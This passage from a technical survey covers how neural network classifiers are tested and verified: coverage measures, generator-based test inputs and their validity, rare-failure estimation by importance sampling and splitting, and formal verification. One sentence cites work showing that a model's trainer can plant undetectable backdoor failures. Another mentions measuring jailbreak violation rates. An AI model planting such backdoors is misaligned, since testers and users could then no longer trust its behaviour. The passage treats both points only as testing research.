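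Harel-Canada and colleagues then tested whether higher coverage goes with more failures. They modified their two attacks to reward evenly spread neuron activity, varied the weight of this reward, and generated 2,095 test suites with more than 200,000 images in total. For each combination of network, attack and threshold, they correlated a suite's coverage with the share of its images that fooled the network. Of the 64 correlations, only two were strongly positive, both for the same network, and 33 were negative.

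The experiment's design probably explains some of the negative correlations. Putting more weight on spreading neuron activity leaves less on causing errors, and the attack's average success rate fell from 65% with no weight on spreading activity to 35% with the largest weight. But the results still count against using coverage as a target. Raising coverage also distorted the tests. In one suite with equal numbers of each digit, the altered images led the network to answer "8" 45% of the time. Harel-Canada and colleagues also ran *DeepXplore* and a related tool on driving scenes and found that many of the resulting images were completely white but were still labeled with the original steering angle.

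*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) offers an explanation for the earlier successes of coverage-guided testing. The tools that raised coverage also searched for adversarial examples, and that search probably found the faults.

### Covering outputs or features instead

Later measures cover larger parts of the network or its output. TensorFuzz keeps a new input if the activity pattern it causes is far enough from every recorded pattern. *Robust Black-box Testing of Deep Neural Networks using Co-Domain Coverage* (Gupta, Saha and Rai, 2024) ignores the inside of the network and uses a grid of outputs. Each row is a predicted class, and each column is a range of confidence, such as 68% to 69%. The tester rotates, crops or blurs an image and keeps the result if its cell in the grid still has room. The grid resembles GWL's bins, but it only records whether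 the search has reached a cell, not how many inputs belong there.

Gupta and colleagues compared eleven coverage measures. For each measure, they started from the same 1,000 correctly classified images and allowed at most 10,000 tries or six hours. The table gives the average number of misclassified images in the final test suites for three of the measures.

| Coverage measure | MNIST | House numbers (SVHN) | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
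|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | 1 | 213 | 62 | 286 |
| TensorFuzz | 459 | 525 | 1,756 | 3,143 |
| Grid of outputs | 1,487 | 2,425 | 2,496 | 5,206 |

The grid did best on all six datasets, but the results partly reflect how many images can be added under each measure. The MNIST network has 236 neurons, and under neuron coverage an image is added only if it activates a new neuron, so the suite can hold at most 236 images. The MNIST grid has 10 classes and 100 confidence ranges, with room for 10 images per cell, so it can hold 10,000 images.

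Finding more errors made retraining only slightly more effective. The grid found three times as many errors as TensorFuzz on MNIST, but when Gupta and colleagues added the suites to the training data, accuracy on randomly altered digits rose from 92.2% to 98.5% with the grid's suite and to 98.3% with TensorFuzz's.

The grid also keeps few overconfident errors, which is a drawback for open-world testing. Only about one place in a hundred is for predictions with at least 99% confidence, and once those places are full, the search discards any further errors of this kind. The search is better suited to finding inputs that leave the network unsure.

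In *Input Distribution Coverage*, Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2023) measure how well a test suite covers the inputs themselves. They train a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks that compresses each image into a short list of numbers, the latent code, and rebuilds the image from it. On a collection of 64 by 64 pictures of simple shapes, a code of six numbers was enough. Five of the numbers corresponded to horizontal position, vertical position, size, rotation and shape, and the sixth did not correspond to anything. Dola and colleagues divide each number's range into intervals and count how many combinations of intervals the test suite reaches. Before counting, they discard inputs that look unlike the training data, so random noise cannot raise the score.

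They report that suites with higher coverage of this kind contain more failures, and that this measure responds to changes in the tests better than neuron coverage does. A leading newer measure, based on the statistics of each layer, does not behave as a coverage measure should. A critical review, *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, points out that its value can go down when testers add tests and depends on the order in which the tests arrive.

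### Searching with an image generator

A latent code can also guide the search itself. Nearly every random change to a picture's pixels adds noise, but a small change to its code can tilt a digit or lengthen a stroke. The basic procedure is:

1. Choose a latent code, or a text description if the generator accepts one.
2. Generate the image.
3. Run the classifier on it.
4. If the classifier's label differs from the intended one, keep the image as a failure.
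5. Otherwise change the code or the text, preferably in a way that has lowered the classifier's confidence, and try again.

The tools differ mainly in how they change the code. Some add random numbers to it. *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) moves it towards the codes of images from other classes, and reports finding more failures and more varied wrong behaviour than comparable methods across five datasets and ten networks.

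Older generators could draw digits but struggled with detailed photographs. Weissl, Riccio and colleagues (2026), in *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation*, used diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture by removing the noise in many small steps. Their method, HyNeA, leaves the diffusion model unchanged and attaches a trainable copy of some of its layers. Each step then combines the two:

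$$z_j=F_j(z_{j-1})+\gamma\,G_j\big(z_{j-1}+\phi(c)\big)$$

Here $z_j$ is the unfinished picture after layer $j$, $F_j$ is the original layer and $G_j$ is its trainable copy. The classifier's current prediction is $c$, and $\phi$ converts $c$ into a form that can be added to the picture. The strength $\gamma$ starts at zero, so the first picture is one the unmodified diffusion model would generate.

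HyNeA generates a picture, runs the classifier on it and measures how far the prediction is from the failure the tester wants. It then adjusts the copied layers to reduce that distance, and repeats. The adjustment starts over for each test picture, so the tester doesn't have to collect examples of similar failures first.

In tests on classifiers and object detectors, Weissl and colleagues compared HyNeA with methods that recombine or disturb latent codes. HyNeA found 20% to 100% more relevant failures in a similar running time. People rated its pictures as up to 90% more realistic, and measures of image quality showed 40% to 100% less visual damage. This is good evidence that the pictures look better than those of earlier generators, but it doesn't establish whether each one still shows what the tester intended. Generator-based testing has had a lot of trouble with pictures that lose their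 intended content.

### How many of the failures are real?

Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, call an input valid if people who know the domain can confidently give it one of the domain's labels. A valid input doesn't have to be realistic, since a heavily edited picture of a dog can look fake and still clearly show a dog. A changed prediction counts as a failure only if the image is valid and keeps its original label. If a generator turns a 5 into a clear 6 and the network classifies it as a 6, the image is valid but the network hasn't made an error.

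They ran five generators on well-known classifiers, starting from images of the digit 5 or of pizza. Each generator produced 100 images reported as misclassified for each of the two digit datasets and 20 for ImageNet. In all, 220 people labelled the images, with two people per image. The table shows the share of reported failures that were real, calculated as the share of images that were valid multiplied by the share of valid images that kept their label. It leaves out images on which the two people disagreed.

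| Generator | What it changes | MNIST | House numbers (SVHN) | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | Pixels | 75% | 61% | 85% |
| DLFuzz | Pixels | 99% | 48% | 95% |
| Sinvad | Latent code | 58% | 8% | 50% |
| Feature Perturbations | Early layers of the generator | 53% | 37% | 100% |
| DeepJanus | Outline of the digit | 93% | 5% | Not tested |

Sinvad's images of house numbers are the most striking case. The two assessors agreed on 74 of the 100 images and accepted 67 as valid digits, but only about six of those were still 5s. Nearly all of Sinvad's reported failures were therefore correct answers or images without a clear label. The ImageNet figures come from very small samples. For Sinvad, the assessors agreed on only ten images, five of which were real failures.

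False alarms are common because the search keeps every image that the network does not classify as the intended digit, including images that no longer show that digit. Suppose a generator accidentally turns 2% of its 5s into other digits, and the network misclassifies 1% of the rest. The search keeps the genuine errors and almost all of the accidental digits, which the network classifies correctly, so about two thirds of the reported failures are false alarms. If a better network makes half as many errors, the share of false alarms rises to about 80%, so checking the labels becomes more important as networks improve.

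Pixel changes do better in the table partly because they stay close to the starting image, but they also explore less. Riccio and Tonella consider such tests more relevant to security than to everyday use, since cameras rarely produce this kind of damage unless they malfunction.

### What the generator cannot draw

One remedy is to keep generated images close to typical ones. *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* (2026) tests one way to do this, which is to shrink the distance between each latent code and the average code. Without shrinking, people accepted 11 of 25 generated MNIST digits as valid (44%). When the distance was shrunk to 0.6 of its original value, they accepted 80%.

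But the digits close to the average code are the most typical ones. Odd handwriting styles and unusual angles lie further out, so shrinking the codes removes them from the search. More generally, a generator trained on the same photographs as the classifier is likely to have the same gaps. If those photographs include no deer on the road, the generator probably won't produce one, and nothing in the test suite will show that deer are missing.

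Automatic filters can have the same blind spot. Riccio and Tonella tested two that reject any image an autoencoder cannot rebuild well. Overall, the filters agreed with people 78% of the time. But both filters rejected all 46 of the DeepJanus house-number images in which people recognized a digit. DeepJanus drew these images in black and white, while the training data were colour photographs. On ImageNet, the filters made the opposite mistake and accepted all of Sinvad's images, including four that people agreed showed no real object. The autoencoder could rebuild those four from familiar textures even though each picture as a whole made no sense.

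The search can also miss failures that the generator can produce. De Vita, Humbatova and Tonella (2025), in *TOPOMAP*, warn that a search may settle in one promising region and neglect others that are harder to reach. They suggest first grouping inputs by their features, then testing each group. In one set of experiments, they checked whether selected inputs would expose faults they had built into networks. With 9% of the inputs, their selection exposed every fault that could be exposed, while a random selection of the same size exposed a fault 65% of the time.

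Pixel attacks, inversion and metamers do not depend on a generator, so they can produce images that no generator would, such as static. Many of those images would never occur in use. Generators and pixel-based searches therefore miss different failures, and a tester who cares about both realistic and meaningless inputs has reason to use both.

### What a number of failures means

A search can prove that a classifier fails on some inputs, but the number of failures it finds depends heavily on the search method. Gupta and colleagues searched the same MNIST network from the same images with the same kinds of changes, and found an average of one misclassified image using neuron coverage and 1,487 using the grid of outputs. Estimating a failure rate would require correcting for how much more often each image comes up in the search than in use, and a search that keeps adjusting towards failures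 usually provides no such correction.

A search that finds no failures within some distance of an image doesn't prove that the network is robust there, because the attack may have been too weak to find them. The boundary distances that Paiton and colleagues measured are therefore upper limits, and a better attack might find a wrong answer closer to the same image.

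## What can be said about inputs that no sample has reached?

A search that finds no failures leaves their frequency open, but a random sample without failures puts an upper limit on it. The formula that earlier limited the share of digits among sampled images works for failures too. If $n$ independent draws from some distribution contain no failure, the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with them is:

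$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from $-\ln 0.05$, which is about 2.996, and statisticians call the shortcut the rule of three. The rule holds for any network and any number of pixels, as long as nobody has used the same sample to adjust the network.

### One failure in a billion

A tester needs three billion draws without a failure to show with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below one in a billion. Measuring a rate of one in a billion with a standard error of 10% of that rate takes about 100 failures, which requires about $10^{11}$ draws.

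Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, ran five million inputs through an image classifier with about two million parameters in roughly an hour. At that speed, three billion inputs would take 25 days, and $10^{11}$ would take more than two years. A person judging one image per second without a break would need 95 years to judge three billion. Testing for such rare failures is therefore practical only when a program can recognize them, for example by checking whether the classifier's label changes when an image is slightly altered.

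The bound applies only to the distribution that the tester sampled. If the deployed model receives no input more than $c$ times as often as the tester's sampler would draw it, its failure rate in use is at most $3c/n$. When $c$ is 10, the tester needs ten times as many draws for the same guarantee. But if the tester draws pixels uniformly, users supply digits, and only one image in $10^{1000}$ is recognizable, then $c$ is at least $10^{1000}$ and the bound is useless.

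A low failure rate can also amount to a great many failures. Even if three billion draws from the space of MNIST-sized images produced no failures, the network could still fail on about $10^{1879}$ images.

### Importance sampling

Rare failures are cheaper to measure if the sampler draws them more often and each one counts for less. This is called importance sampling. If $p(x)$ is the chance of input $x$ under the distribution of interest and $q(x)$ is its chance under the sampler, then

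$$\sum_x p(x)\,\text{fail}(x)=\sum_x q(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\text{fail}(x)$$

so each failure that the sampler draws counts as $p(x)/q(x)$ of a failure.

Suppose a network fails only when 30 particular pixels of a black and white image are all white. If each pixel is white with probability 1/2, this happens in one of $2^{30}$ images, or about one in a billion. A sampler that makes those pixels white with probability 0.9 produces the pattern in $0.9^{30}$, or 4.2%, of its images. Each failure is then weighted by $(0.5/0.9)^{30}$, or $2.2\times10^{-8}$. A thousand draws would contain about 42 failures, which gives an estimate of $9.2\times10^{-10}$, compared with a true rate of $9.3\times10^{-10}$.

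This works only if the sampler favours the right inputs. If the network also fails when all 30 pixels are black, the true rate doubles, but the same sampler would draw that pattern only once in $10^{30}$ images. The method is still correct on average, because that one draw would get a weight of about $10^{21}$. But nearly every run would give half the true rate, with no sign of an error.

### Multilevel splitting

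Another method, multilevel splitting, reaches a rare failure through a series of less rare events. Kahn and Harris described the idea in 1951, in work on particles passing through matter. It requires a score $s(x)$ that rises as an input gets closer to failure. For a classifier, this can be the highest logit of any wrong class minus the logit of the right class. If failure starts at a score of $\tau$, its probability is a product:

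$$P(s\ge\tau)=\prod_{k=1}^{K}P\big(s\ge L_k\mid s\ge L_{k-1}\big)$$

The levels $L_k$ rise from minus infinity to $\tau$, and each factor is the share of inputs above one level that are also above the next. The adaptive version chooses the levels as it goes:

1. Draw $N$ inputs from the distribution of interest and compute their scores.
2. Set the next level so that a tenth of the inputs lie above it.
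3. Discard the rest, and copy the survivors until there are $N$ inputs again.
4. Change each copy at random many times, rejecting any change that takes it below the level. The acceptance rule also keeps the inputs in proportion to their original probabilities.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the level reaches $\tau$, then multiply the shares.

In this worked example, the score follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and failure starts at 9.26. Only one input in $10^{20}$ scores that high. The table shows some of the levels the procedure would find without random error.

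| Level | Score | Share of all inputs above it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.28 | $10^{-1}$ |
| 2 | 2.33 | $10^{-2}$ |
| 3 | 3.09 | $10^{-3}$ |
| 5 | 4.26 | $10^{-5}$ |
| 10 | 6.36 | $10^{-10}$ |
| 20 | 9.26 | $10^{-20}$ |

After 20 levels, the product is $0.1^{20}=10^{-20}$. If the $N$ inputs at each level are independent, each factor has a relative variance of $9/N$, and these variances add up. With 10,000 inputs per level, the relative error of the result is

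$$\sqrt{\frac{20\times 9}{10{,}000}}\approx 13\%$$

Webb and colleagues often gave each copy 1,000 random changes per level. At that setting, this example would require about 200 million runs of the network, while plain sampling would need about $6\times10^{21}$ for the same precision. The real error would be somewhat larger than 13%, because copies of the same survivor remain similar. If the random changes mixed the inputs perfectly and the score varied continuously, the estimate would be correct on average, whereas GWL has no comparable guarantee.

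### Splitting applied to classifiers

Webb and colleagues first tested splitting on a small network that predicts from six numbers whether two vehicles will collide. The network came with 500 properties that formal verification could check. Of these, 172 have at least one input that violates them, and 328 have none. Splitting found a violation for all 172, and a typical run took about three seconds. Ten billion plain samples took about three minutes per property and missed the eight rarest violations. Both methods correctly gave a violation rate of zero for the 328 properties without violations.

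They then estimated the probability that a classifier mislabels a test image after a small random change to its pixels, with all such changes equally likely. They did this for small networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and for the classifier with two million parameters. The estimates agreed with those from plain sampling where failures were common enough for plain sampling to check them.

If an image has no failures nearby, the levels rise but never reach $\tau$. Webb and colleagues therefore stopped each run when the estimate fell below $e^{-250}$, or about $10^{-109}$, and treated the rate as zero. With this cut-off, they tracked the failure rate of an MNIST network during training meant to protect it against pixel changes of up to 0.1. The rate fell for changes of up to 0.2, but for changes of up to 0.3 it began to rise again after about 20 rounds of training. They could not compare these results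 with proofs because the method for certifying robustness ran out of memory for changes of either size.

An image's neighbourhood can contain adversarial examples even if their rate is below $10^{-109}$. Pixel changes of up to 0.1 allow up to 51 shades per pixel, so the neighbourhood of one MNIST image contains up to $51^{784}$, or about $10^{1339}$, images. A rate of $10^{-109}$ could therefore still mean $10^{1230}$ adversarial examples. Webb and colleagues accept this limit and recommend their measure for inputs that arise by chance rather than inputs chosen by an attacker.

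The choice of score greatly affects the accuracy of the estimate. *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) scored altered MNIST digits by how close they were to known failures in the internal representation of a separately trained network. Its estimates of the misclassification rate had errors 400 to 500 times smaller than the same splitting approach produced with a conventional score, which consistently overestimated the rate. Building the *SCARCE* score requires labelled examples of failures, so the method is better suited to measuring a known kind of failure than to discovering a new one.

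### Rare outputs of small language models

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tried to estimate rates too low for plain sampling, using three small transformers with one, two and four layers. The models read strings of random tokens (words and word fragments) drawn from eight distributions, such as English words or pieces of Python code in random order. For each distribution, Wu and Hilton estimated how often a model would rank a given token as the most likely to come next.

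To get reference values, they ran $2^{32}$ (about 4.3 billion) random strings through each model. They then picked tokens that ranked first for between one in 100,000 and one in a billion strings. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times, so plain sampling would almost always have given an estimate of zero.

The importance sampling method that worked best on the larger models draws a string $x$ with a probability proportional to

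$$p(x)\,e^{M_t(x)/T}$$

where $M_t(x)$ is the logit of the target token and $T$ is a constant. When all strings are equally likely, these are the weights of parallel tempering with $\beta=1/T$. As in GWL, the gradient suggests which replacements to try.

Wu and Hilton also tested activation extrapolation, which can estimate the probability of a target token without finding any string that produces it. One version records the model's last internal signal for each of 65,536 random strings and splits each signal into two uncorrelated parts. It then combines every first part with every second part to make 4.3 billion artificial signals, and computes how many would produce the target. A simpler version fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's logit and the highest logit, and estimates the probability from the curve's tail.

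Importance sampling did best overall, followed by the recombined signals. The bell curve barely beat a constant guess, which is a reason not to estimate rare failures from the shape of common results.

These rankings depended on a correction that is not available in practice. Importance sampling often gave estimates of exactly zero, so Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the known answers for other tokens. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) compared the methods on the same models with a score that can handle zeros. Importance sampling frequently gave zero for the rarest tokens, while recombining the signals gave estimates that were too high.

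They also introduced a version of splitting that changes the model's internal signals instead of its text. Its estimates were centred closest to the true values, but they varied more from token to token than those from recombined signals. Across methods, the spread of the errors ranged from a factor of about 4 to more than 1,000 (0.6 to 3.1 powers of ten). The reference values are imprecise too. A token with a rate of one in a billion appears only about four times in 4.3 billion strings, which gives a standard error of 48%.

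The ranking also depends on how much each kind of error matters. When Parulekar and Liu penalized underestimates much more heavily than overestimates, recombining signals beat their own method because its errors were overestimates. Some of the internal signals that their splitting method reaches may not correspond to any text, a problem that splitting on images does not have.

Wang and colleagues applied their method to jailbreaks, prompts that get a language model to break its safety rules. They imagined a population of users in which at least one in a thousand was attempting a jailbreak, and estimated the rate of violations with an average error of 2.6%. But the reference rates were uncertain by about 28%, so the experiment does not establish that the method is that accurate.

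### When nothing leads towards the failure

Splitting and importance sampling work well when the score rises as inputs get closer to a failure. Suppose a classifier fails only when 67 particular pixels of a black and white image match a secret pattern. The failure rate under the uniform measure is $2^{-67}$, or about $7\times10^{-21}$, which is close to the rate in the worked example. If each matching pixel raises the score a little, splitting will find the pattern easily. If the score does not change until the last pixel matches, the inputs that survive each level will have scored high for some other reason, and splitting will not find the pattern.

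Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a cryptographic function that turns any input into 256 random-looking bits. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen output, so importance sampling would estimate that output's probability as zero. Treating the bits as random gives a probability of $2^{-256}$ without finding such an input. Extrapolation would therefore do better than importance sampling here, although it did worse in their experiments. Treating the bits as random assumes that the function has no hidden exceptions, which may be false if someone has tampered with the model. Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone who trains a classifier can plant failures that no practical test can detect.

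Sampling guided by a score that rises toward failure can still miss the failure if the score also rises elsewhere. Kanjilal and Bect (2026), in *Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis*, describe how samples can get trapped in one region when failures lie in several, which makes the estimate inaccurate. For example, suppose that 9,999 out of 10,000 inputs above the fifth level are in a region where the score soon stops rising, and the rest are in a region that leads to failure. A run with 10,000 inputs above that level would have one input in the second region on average, and a 37% chance of having none. Kanjilal and Bect choose the levels so that inputs are kept in several directions.

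### Proving a property for a whole region

Formal verification can cover inputs that no sampler would find, because it either proves that the network's outputs meet a condition for every input in a region or produces an input for which they do not.

The fastest current tools combine bounds with splitting into cases. A network with one input $x$ and two ReLU units shows how this works:

$$y=\text{ReLU}(x)+\text{ReLU}(-x)$$

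Suppose we want to prove that $y$ is at most 1.5 whenever $x$ is between −1 and 1. Each unit's output is between 0 and 1, so their sum is at most 2. That bound is correct but too weak to prove the claim. If we split the region at 0, then for $x\ge0$ the second unit gives 0, so $y$ is at most 1. The same reasoning works for $x\le0$, and the two cases prove the claim for every value in the region, including those that nobody has tried.

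One of the first successes was with ACAS Xu, a system of 45 networks that compute how an unmanned aircraft should turn to avoid a collision. Each network has 300 ReLU units and only five inputs, which describe the positions, directions and speeds of that aircraft and another. One property requires the score for "clear of conflict" to stay below a fixed limit when the other aircraft is far away and much slower.

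In 2017, Katz and colleagues published Reluplex, a program that could check such properties. Each ReLU unit is either on or off, and once we fix which units are on, the network is linear and easy to analyse. But 300 units have up to $2^{300}$, or about $10^{90}$, combinations, too many to check one by one. Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard way to solve systems of linear inequalities. It lets a candidate solution temporarily break some of the ReLU rules, then repairs the violations one at a time. It considers a unit's on and off cases separately only when repairs keep failing.

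The original checks took between seconds and days, and some did not finish. Verification has since improved a great deal. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report that three tools settled all 186 questions about these networks with a limit of 116 seconds each. The tools proved the property in 139 cases and found a violation in 47.

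### Why counting violations is even harder

No known method can verify every ReLU network quickly, because a network can encode hard logic puzzles. One such puzzle, 3-SAT, is to decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions such as "a or b or not c". The problem is NP-complete, which means a proposed solution is easy to check, but every known algorithm can take exponentially long to find one. VNN-COMP includes 100 networks that encode such puzzles.

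We can build such a network from two simple parts. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the condition above becomes

$$1-\text{ReLU}\big(1-a-b-(1-c)\big)$$

which is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not. To rule out values between true and false, we add an output that sums

$$x-\text{ReLU}(2x-1)$$

over all the variables. Each term is 0 when $x$ is 0 or 1 and positive in between. The question for the verifier is whether any input satisfies all the conditions while keeping this sum at 0. A verifier that was fast on every network would solve every such puzzle quickly. Verifying ReLU networks is itself NP-complete, although many practical cases are much easier than the worst ones.

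In this construction, each solution of the puzzle corresponds to exactly one input that violates the property, so counting the violations means counting the solutions. Computer scientists believe this is much harder than deciding whether a solution exists. Computing the output distribution $\rho(z)$ exactly is at least as hard, because its value at the right output would be the number of solutions. Approximate counting is easier in theory, since randomized methods need only a moderate number of yes-or-no answers, but getting each answer requires solving another NP-complete problem.

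### Regions with a known output

Preimage approximation works backwards from an output to the inputs that produce it. The exact set usually has far too many flat pieces to describe, so the aim is to find a simpler region inside it or around it. If $V_{\text{in}}$ and $V_{\text{out}}$ are the shares of the input space in the inner and outer regions, the true share $V$ lies between them:

$$V_{\text{in}}\le V\le V_{\text{out}}$$

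These limits are certain, unlike a sampling estimate, but they can be very far apart.

*Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* (Labbaf, Kolárik et al., 2025) uses a related method to find inner regions. A solver first proves that the network must assign a given input to its class. The method then extracts from the proof a set of inequalities that guarantees the same class for every input satisfying them. This took 0.04 seconds per patient for a network that estimates heart attack risk from 13 measurements, and about ten seconds per image for an MNIST network with 200 hidden units. For the MNIST network, most versions of the method produced inequalities that let every pixel vary, but attempts to simplify the inequalities mostly ran out of time. The paper does not report how large the regions are for either network.

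An outer region, which is certain to contain every violation of a property, can greatly reduce the number of samples needed. Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, propose calculating such a region, then using importance sampling to estimate how much of it violates the property. Suppose the region has a probability of $10^{-6}$ and one input in a thousand inside it is a violation. The overall violation rate is then $10^{-9}$, and about 100,000 draws from the region would measure it to within 10%, compared with $10^{11}$ draws from the whole distribution. Because the region is proven to contain every violation, the method also rules out violations elsewhere, which splitting cannot do. But if the region covers most of the input space, the method barely reduces the number of draws.

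### How much the proofs cover

The largest network entered in VNN-COMP 2026 was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Teams tried to verify its robustness to changes ranging from a single pixel to all 150,528 input values, though they did not necessarily prove it in every case. The competition's two vision transformers for classifying CIFAR-10 images had at most 76,000 parameters, because their designers had reduced the number of layers to make verification feasible.

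How hard a proof is depends on the question and on how the network was trained, as well as on the network's size. Ladner and colleagues report a test with six image classifiers trained to be provably robust. The competition's winning tool had 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 questions and could not settle 2,994 of them. For one CIFAR-10 network, it ran out of time on 14% of the images. That network classified 85.4% of the test images correctly, and the tool proved that 60.3% would keep their correct label under any change of up to two shades per value.

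Each of those proofs covers up to $5^{3072}$, or about $10^{2147}$, images. This is far more than any sampler could visit, but a tiny part of the $10^{7398}$ possible images. Proofs for all 10,000 test images would together cover at most one image in $10^{5247}$.

Proofs that cover an entire input space exist for networks whose input is only a few numbers. One set of VNN-COMP questions concerns networks that check whether a control system stays safe. A state consists of two to six numbers, and the property must hold for every state within fixed limits. Three tools settled all 12 questions, proving the property in six and finding a violation in the other six.

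Verifiers can also be wrong. In the main part of the competition, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one verdict that was incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. The winner gave one such verdict, and an unfinished newcomer gave 955. Rounding can also cause errors, because many verifiers assume exact arithmetic while computers round at every step. An input very close to a limit can therefore pass in the proof but fail in the running network. The organizers hope eventually to require a proof that another program can check for every claim that a property holds.

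### Writing down the property

A proof needs a condition written in terms of the network's inputs and outputs. Engineers can write one for aircraft, because distance and speed are inputs to the network. For a digit reader, we might want to prove that it is never confident about an image without a recognizable digit. Low confidence is easy to write as a limit on the logits, but nobody has a formula that picks out recognizable digits from their pixels. Finding one would probably be about as hard as building a perfect classifier, judging by Tramèr and colleagues' argument about distance measures. Robustness proofs avoid the problem by using a small region around a labelled image, but some images in that region may show a different digit.

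An image generator can partly replace the missing formula. In one VNN-COMP benchmark, a generator turns five input numbers into a picture of a road scene with a vehicle at a specified distance. The property to prove is that a second network, given the picture, estimates a distance close to the specified one. Having only five inputs makes the proof easier, but the proof covers only pictures that this generator can produce.

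A second model could also act as the judge. Wu and Hilton suggest that one could define "writes buggy code" as the event that GPT-4, when asked, says the code contains bugs. Similarly, we could train a network to recognize digits and use its output in the property, since a trained network is a very long formula. A proof would then establish that the classifier is never confident when the judge's output is "no digit". But the judge could still be wrong about strange images, since its own training data would cover almost none of the input space.

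## How far do these methods scale to modern architectures?

Formal verification has to account for everything inside a network, whereas a sampler only has to run the network and, usually, compute its gradients. Anyone with a model's weights can therefore start a sampler on it, whatever the model's size. Whether the sampler gives a usable answer in reasonable time depends on several factors, not all of which grow with the model.

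### What makes sampling slow

Larger inputs need longer walks because GWL changes one pixel at a time, so replacing a whole image takes at least as many steps as the image has pixels. Larger inputs also widen the range of log counts. In Wang-Landau sampling, each step adds $F$ to the estimate for one bin. If the log count of the small digit network fell evenly from 4,347 to 0 across its 73 bins, the estimates would have to add up to about $73\times4347/2$, or 159,000, so the first round would take at least that many steps with $F=1$. Doubling the number of pixels would double this minimum. A larger starting $F$ would lower it but leave a rougher estimate for later rounds to correct.

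The compute needed for each step depends on both the model and the input. A convolutional network runs the same filters at every position, so an image with four times as many pixels needs about four times as much compute. For a transformer reading a short text, compute grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, so a step on a model with 7 billion parameters needs about 56 times as much as one on a model with 124 million. Extra computers help only partly, because each step of a walk starts from the result of the previous one. Liu and colleagues also note that two walks cannot update the same histogram without corrupting the counts, although separate walks can cover separate ranges of logits.

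Barriers depend on the function that a network has learned, and its size does not reveal them. Ram and Ram (2026), in *From Predictors to Samplers via the Training Trajectory*, give an example in which every pixel is 1 or −1 and the score is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{d}x_i+\gamma\prod_{i=1}^{d}x_i$$

Flipping any pixel changes the sign of the product. If the product is 1 and $\gamma$ is 10, flipping a pixel from −1 to 1 adds 2 to the sum but lowers the $\gamma$ term by 20, so the score falls by 18. A walk that weights inputs by $e^{\text{score}}$ accepts such a flip about once in 66 million tries, even though the best image has every pixel at 1. Wang-Landau weights help a walk cross drops like this, but they do not help when the score is 1 for one exact pattern and 0 for everything else.

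The number of outputs matters because a histogram of several outputs needs a bin for every combination of values. Pakman and colleagues used a two-dimensional histogram to count network weights by training and test accuracy together. With 100 bins for each of ten logits, a histogram would have $10^{20}$ bins, and a walk that visited a billion per second would take about 3,000 years to visit each once. Researchers therefore usually record one number, such as the logit of a single class, and repeat the run if they want another.

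The amount of human labelling grows with the number of bins and the number of samples per bin, but not directly with the number of pixels or parameters. However, the inputs come from the model under test, so people must label new inputs for every new model, whereas they label a test set only once.

It is sometimes possible to calculate an output distribution without sampling. Within each flat-sided region of a ReLU network, the output is a linear function of the input. *ReLU Networks as Random Functions* (2025) uses this to write the output distribution as a sum over regions:

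$$p(y)=\sum_i P(x\in\mathcal X_i)\,p(y\mid x\in\mathcal X_i)$$

Here $\mathcal X_i$ is one region, and the sum covers every region that inputs can occupy. Summing over regions avoids barriers, but a single layer of 100 ReLU units can have up to $2^{100}$ regions, so the exact sum quickly has too many terms to compute.

### ResNet-18 on handwritten digits

In the study that introduced GWL, Liu and colleagues also tried it on ResNet-18, a convolutional network with about 11 million parameters. They trained ResNet-18 on the same 0s and 1s as the small digit network, and it classified every test image correctly. The input space was the same, so any extra difficulty came from ResNet-18 itself.

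In the first round, the sampler covered logits from about −220 to −33. A logit of −220 gives a probability of about $10^{-96}$ that the image shows a 1, far more extreme than the small network's output for static. The sampled images contained nothing recognizable. Near −33, the estimated log count dropped abruptly and the walk reached no higher logits, although real digits have logits above this point.

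Liu and colleagues then ran the sampler separately on logits from −30 to 20. The images resembled those from the small network, with noise around a black centre or background, but the noisy borders were wider. The sampler was still slow to reach some of the logits that real digits receive. The published histogram comes from the second round. They state that this run had not converged, and they draw no conclusions from it about the distribution.

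The histograms from the two runs also cannot be joined, because joining requires some overlap and one run ended at −33 while the other began at −30. We therefore cannot determine from these results how much rarer this network's logits for real digits are than its logits for static.

### A sentiment classifier

The next network was DistilBERT, a small language model that Liu and colleagues tuned to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. They chose it because their sampler was too slow for larger language models. The tuned model classified 91% of the test sentences correctly.

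A language model reads text as tokens from a fixed vocabulary, here about 30,000 tokens. The longest sentence in the dataset had 66 tokens, so Liu and colleagues defined the input space as all sequences of that length. They ran the sampler until they judged it had converged, then inspected 15 bins with around 200 texts each. The texts were strings of unrelated words. Those with high scores contained positive words such as "dazzling", which the network seemed to respond to regardless of grammar. Liu and colleagues put the network's precision at or close to zero. They also sampled sequences of 10 tokens, a more typical sentence length, and again found no fluent sentences.

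A classifier could reasonably label a jumble of words containing "dazzling" as positive, but the printed examples have a logit of 7, which the sigmoid converts to 99.9% confidence.

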